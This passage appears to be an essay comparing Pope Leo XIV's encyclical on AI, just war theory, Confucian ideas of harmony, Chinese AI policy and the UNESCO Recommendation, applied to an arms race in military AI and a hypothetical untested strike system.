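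In paragraph 110, Leo XIV writes that AI must be "disarmed", by which he means freed from the mentality of armed competition, which he also finds in business and in the contest for knowledge. He describes a race for better algorithms and bigger datasets, driven by the desire for geopolitical or commercial dominance. Disarming AI also means breaking up monopoly control, opening the technology to public debate, and rejecting the idea that technical power gives anyone a right to govern. It does not mean giving AI up. He defends "a slower pace in adopting AI" as a form of care, because laws and institutions develop more slowly than the technology.

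The pope's idea of disarming AI goes further than the proposals to limit training runs. If Washington and Beijing capped their computing power but kept AI to themselves, they would slow the race without disarming AI in his sense. But inspectors can't check a government's motives the way they can count its chips, so his idea is more useful for judging agreements than for writing them.

The encyclical also extends an old Catholic principle, the universal destination of goods, which holds that God gave the earth to everyone, so the right to own property is always subordinate to everyone's right to use what the earth provides. Leo XIV includes patents, algorithms, digital platforms, infrastructure and data among these goods. Under this principle, a company could keep a dangerous model closed, but it would have to show that doing so serves people in general. Someone who doesn't believe in God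 can still reach a similar conclusion from the secular arguments for sharing.

### His requirements for AI in war

Leo XIV considers it wrong to entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to AI, because moral judgment involves conscience and recognizing the other as a person. In paragraph 200 he sets three requirements:

- People must be able to trace and reconstruct how a system used in war reached its decisions, so that nobody can blame the machine.
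- Lethal force must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control".
- Countries must agree on a shared framework to curb the technological arms race and protect civilians and the infrastructure they need to survive.

The second requirement is stricter than the promise Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit. An officer who approved the Minab strike without checking the old record would have kept that promise but would hardly have been in effective control. The pope adds that speed should never be the supreme motive for irreversible decisions in war. Decode39's *Leo XIV warns against AI-driven warfare* notes that the pope's letter came as the Trump administration pushed for faster military innovation to compete with China.

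The requirements do not settle some hard cases. A gun that automatically shoots down an unmanned rocket kills nobody, but the same gun might fire at a crewed aircraft. An army could not tell whether the second requirement applied without knowing which of these targets the gun could attack.

### Whether just war theory is outdated

Under just war theory, an attack on a rival's AI project would have to meet conditions such as just cause, last resort and proportionality. In paragraph 192, Leo XIV writes that the theory has too often served to justify any kind of war and "is now outdated", though he adds that this is "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". He argues that humanity has better tools for resolving conflicts, including dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness.

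The Reuters reporter McElwee (2026) described this as repudiating a teaching the Church had used since at least the fifth century. The theologian Winright (2026) disagrees in *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?*, pointing out that the encyclical itself relies on last resort, proportionality and the protection of civilians. The philosopher Edward Feser, quoted in Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?*, thinks the pope rejects only uses of the theory that go beyond strict defense.

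The pope's later remarks support both readings. On a flight to Madrid in June, he told reporters that "the notion of a just war no longer applies", but also that in Iran "the criteria for a just war are not present", according to Letters from Leo's *"No Just War" in Iran*. The second remark makes sense only if the criteria still have some use, so the narrower reading fits his reasoning better, although the first remark, taken literally, supports the broader one.

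Cusimano Love (2026), in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, sees the passage as part of a longer shift from just war to "just peace". Just war theory mainly covers when and how to fight, while just peace is about preventing wars, ending them and repairing relations afterward, through practices such as truth-telling, reconciliation and including the communities that a conflict has harmed. She considers just peace the majority position in the Church and notes that the encyclical mentions peace 67 times and just war once. The shift began long before Leo. During the Second World War, Pius XII called war "out of date" as a way of solving international conflicts, according to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo begins to update just war theory* (2026).

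Critics of abandoning just war theory ask what would replace it. Word on Fire's *'Magnifica Humanitas' and the Just War Theory* (2026) warns that without it, war might be guided only by efficiency or by a realism that excludes ethics. The Washington Stand argues that the theory was meant to make war harder to justify, so dropping it could remove a restraint. Governments have abused the theory, but Winright responds by citing the Jesuit theologian John Courtney Murray, who said that the Ten Commandments don't lose their force because people break them.

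Catholic leaders are still working out their position on just-war doctrine. The 178 cardinals who met in Rome in June discussed it at length, according to Catholic News Service's *Cardinals describe candid discussions on war, synodality at Pope Leo's consistory*. Cardinal Robert McElroy of Washington said afterward that no war is just, but that military force is sometimes morally legitimate. He expects further theological study. In October the Vatican's foreign minister, Archbishop Paul Gallagher, warned against a "dangerous pacifism" and said the Church should reformulate the doctrine for today without abandoning it, InfoVaticana's *Gallagher defiende la doctrina de la guerra justa* (2026) reports. Mathis (2026), in *Is the Catholic Church's just-war theory obsolete?*, describes the task as finding a "successor theory".

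A preventive attack on an AI project, such as bombing a data center because it might produce a dangerous model, would be unjustified under either the old just-war theory or the narrower one. Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the Vatican's doctrine office, told the June meeting that leaders misuse Catholic teaching when they cite "unproven preparatory actions" to justify preventive wars, according to Catholic Culture's *DDF prefect condemns just-war justifications for preventive wars*.

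The dispute matters more for defending others. In 2000 John Paul II said that when civilians face an unjust aggressor and peaceful efforts have failed, other countries may have a duty to disarm the aggressor. Paragraph 192 doesn't settle whether "self-defense in the strictest sense" covers only the victim or also those who come to the victim's aid. If it covers only the victim, no other country could justly send troops to help Taiwan resist an invasion. If it covers both, Catholic teaching has changed much less.

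### The realist objection

Realists object that restraint rewards aggressors. If one state waits to test its weapons properly and its rival doesn't, the rival may gain enough of an advantage to threaten or invade it, and its citizens would then suffer because their government acted responsibly. Catholic Culture's *No, the just-war tradition is not 'outdated'* makes the related point that an unjust peace can have worse consequences than a war. Word on Fire objects that the encyclical implies that the two sides in a war are morally equivalent, and argues that in Ukraine only one side deliberately attacks civilians.

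Leo XIV replies that the realists see that force often prevails and wrongly resign themselves to the idea that it always will. He recommends a "healthy realism", which starts from each side's interests and fears and looks for workable paths to peace, such as patient negotiation and verifiable guarantees. He also rejects the belief that security requires nuclear deterrence.

This answers fatalism well, but it is a weaker answer to a government with a hostile neighbor. Negotiators on AI still lack guarantees that both sides can verify. Paragraph 194 blames the belief in deterrence for a new arms race, but doesn't show that peace between the nuclear powers would have lasted without deterrence.

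Ukraine is the hardest case for the pope's position. CFR's *The pope's mandate on AI is a moral safeguard for our times* largely supports the encyclical but counts Ukraine's AI-enabled drones as legitimate defense. The pope accepts self-defense, but he calls his requirements for weapons non-negotiable and makes no exception for the victim of an invasion. A Ukrainian drone that loses its radio link and then chooses a soldier to attack would break the second requirement, yet a defender that gave up such drones might lose ground to an invader that used them.

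### Harmony as a balance of differences

The pope's distinction between harmony and uniformity has a much older Chinese counterpart. The philosopher Chenyang Li argues that harmony (*he*) is the central Confucian ideal, and that people misunderstand it as agreement or sameness (*tong*). Confucius said that a good person seeks harmony and not sameness, while a petty person does the opposite.

Li draws on a story from the sixth century BC. The Duke of Qi said that he was in harmony with a courtier who always agreed with him. His minister Yan Ying replied that they were merely the same. He compared harmony to a soup in which a cook balances water, vinegar, salt and plums with fish or meat. Nobody would want a soup made by adding water to water. Similarly, when a ruler's plan is mostly good but has a flaw, a minister contributes to harmony by pointing out the flaw.

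In Li's account, harmony is a process that begins with different parties and some tension between them. The parties change as they adjust to one another, and they have to renew the balance whenever conditions change. No fixed order exists beforehand. The United States and China could therefore live in harmony without adopting the same political system or chatbot rules. They could even compete, as long as the competition made both better, as when two laboratories build on each other's medical research. An AI race driven by fear lacks this mutual improvement because each side adjusts to the other only to protect itself.

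Li's ideal includes no rule for when a government should stop adjusting. Although a country can balance its interests with those of a trade competitor, it can't balance its survival with the aims of a neighbor that wants to conquer it.

### All under heaven

The Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang applies similar ideas to the whole world. He takes the term *tianxia*, "all under heaven", from the Zhou dynasty, which came to power about 3,000 years ago. The Zhou were a small people who had defeated a much larger state, and they couldn't control so many others by force. According to Zhao, they therefore designed an order in which the others gained more from cooperating than from rebelling.

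Zhao thinks international politics fails because it starts from nations, each seeking its own advantage, and has no institution that belongs to the world as a whole. A *tianxia* system would include everyone, leaving no foreigners to treat as enemies. States would try first to minimize the harm they do to each other and only then to maximize their own gains.

Zhao also proposes a test for progress that he calls a Confucian improvement, in which each party must gain whenever another does. This is more demanding than a Pareto improvement, the economists' term for a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. An AI trade deal that made Americans richer and left Kenyans where they were would be a Pareto improvement but not a Confucian one.

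The political scientist William Callahan objected in 2008 that *tianxia* could replace Western dominance with a new hierarchy centered on China. He has historical grounds for this, since the Zhou took power by conquest and their king stood above all other rulers as the Son of Heaven. Zhao answers that he has taken a principle from the Zhou, not their empire. He says his world order would belong to everyone, and countries would join because it benefited them. This answers the objection to the idea itself, but an attempt to put it into practice could still create such a hierarchy. Someone would have to settle disputes and enforce the decisions, and Zhao says much more about the spirit of such an institution than about who could remove its leaders.

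### Harmony in Chinese AI policy

Chinese officials have used this vocabulary in AI policy for years. In 2019 a government expert committee published eight principles for AI, and the first was "harmony and friendliness". The Beijing AI Principles, which a state-backed research institute and several universities issued the same year, called for harmony and cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 refers to a "community with a shared future for mankind". It claims that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system, and opposes exclusive blocs and technological barriers.

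These texts serve China's interests as well as its ideals, since a ban on technological barriers would rule out American export controls. That doesn't make the principle wrong, but a government that sincerely wanted a shared future would also accept limits on itself, and Chinese policy on this is mixed. A national plan from 2017 aims to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030.

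Leo XIV also hopes for "a community with a shared future", but he wants independent checks on AI and a say for local communities, schools and associations. China's initiative puts more weight on the sovereignty of governments.

The most serious criticism concerns how a state treats its own people. The same 2017 plan describes AI as irreplaceable for maintaining social stability, partly because it can detect shifts in what groups of people think. Rules from 2023 require public chatbots in China to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes harmony. After the Communist Party made a "harmonious society" its goal in the 2000s, Chinese internet users began to say that deleted posts had "been harmonized".

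Defenders of Confucian harmony can answer that censorship in the name of harmony misuses the idea. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 produces sameness, which Yan Ying warned the duke against when he compared harmony to soup. Confucian texts also require officials to correct their rulers and children to correct their parents.

But the duke could have dismissed Yan Ying, or worse. A duty to speak up protects a critic only if the ruler agrees to listen, and it traditionally fell on officials more than on ordinary people. Li's version of harmony is a good reason to protect dissent, but to do so in practice, a country would also need legal rights and courts that could rule against the government.

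### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It rests on four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusion, and "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". The Recommendation isn't a treaty and has no penalties.

The last value treats every person as part of a greater whole that thrives when all its parts can thrive. AI should not turn individuals or groups against each other or threaten their coexistence. A recommendation algorithm that spread hatred between two ethnic groups would violate this value even if it broke no law and both groups had equal access to it. Because the value applies alongside human rights, a government can't properly invoke peace to silence its critics. The text also rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

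Since 2021 UNESCO has concentrated on helping governments apply the Recommendation. Countries use its Readiness Assessment Methodology to review their laws, economy, education, infrastructure and social conditions. By 2025 more than 70 countries had begun or finished such a review, and Chile, one of the first, used its results to revise its national AI policy. A second tool, the Ethical Impact Assessment, helps public agencies examine a particular AI system before they buy or use it. In 2024 eight companies, including Microsoft, Lenovo and Mastercard, promised to apply the Recommendation in their own work.

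These steps have improved planning more than they have restrained anyone. Governments carry out the reviews with UNESCO's help and face no penalty for ignoring the results. China accepted the text, yet its police still run one of the world's largest camera surveillance systems. The United States was not a UNESCO member in 2021, rejoined in 2023, and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. The Recommendation covers eleven policy areas, including health and culture, but not defense.

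### A brief lead from a poorly tested weapon

Suppose a state has built an AI system that finds enemy missile launchers and orders strikes on them. Proper testing would take eight months, and a rival will have a similar system in six. The state will lead for six months if it fields its system now, but it will have no lead if it finishes the tests first.

Leo XIV's requirements rule this out. A system that orders strikes itself removes human control over lethal force, and if it is untested, nobody could responsibly answer for its mistakes. The motive is also the armed competition he wants to end. Under the UNESCO Recommendation, the state should assess the system's risks first and, as a rule, should not leave life-and-death decisions to it. Li would probably object that the lead would force the rival to react out of fear.

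Zhao argues that a strategy is irrational if it backfires once everyone copies it. Suppose the lead adds 4 to the payoff of the state that has it and takes 4 from its rival's, while each untested system takes 1 from both because of possible accidents. A state that fields its system alone gains 3, and its rival loses 5. Once the rival copies it, the lead disappears and each state loses 2, so the strategy fails Zhao's test. But these payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If one state follows the test and holds back while its rival fields a system anyway, the state that holds back loses 5 instead of 2.

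All the traditions reject the original plan, but they differ once the facts change.

| Change to the case | Leo XIV | Li and Zhao | UNESCO Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests show that the system is safe, a person approves each strike, and the lead survives | Still wrong if the aim is dominance | Still wrong unless the rival gains too | Meets the rules on safety and human control |
| The rival has already invaded | Defense is legitimate, but people must control lethal force | Defense is legitimate, with no specific rule for AI | No military rules, but people should keep life-and-death decisions |

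The first variation removes the danger from poor testing, leaving only the relationship between the two states to consider. UNESCO's value of peaceful societies could count against the system, but it is too general to decide the matter. The pope and Zhao give clearer answers, but a realist would find them hard to accept because almost any useful weapon gives its owner an advantage. The pope could distinguish a system that only protects a state's own territory from one that threatens the rival's launchers, though many weapons can do both.

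In the second variation, Confucian tradition permits resistance. Mencius advised the ruler of Teng, a small state between two powerful ones, to dig moats, build walls and defend them together with his people. He thought the plan would work only if the people were willing to die rather than desert their ruler, so good government was part of the defense. His advice doesn't cover whether a general should switch on an untested system. The general can answer that with the pope's requirement that a person remain in effective control of each lethal decision, even if the invader's machines are faster.
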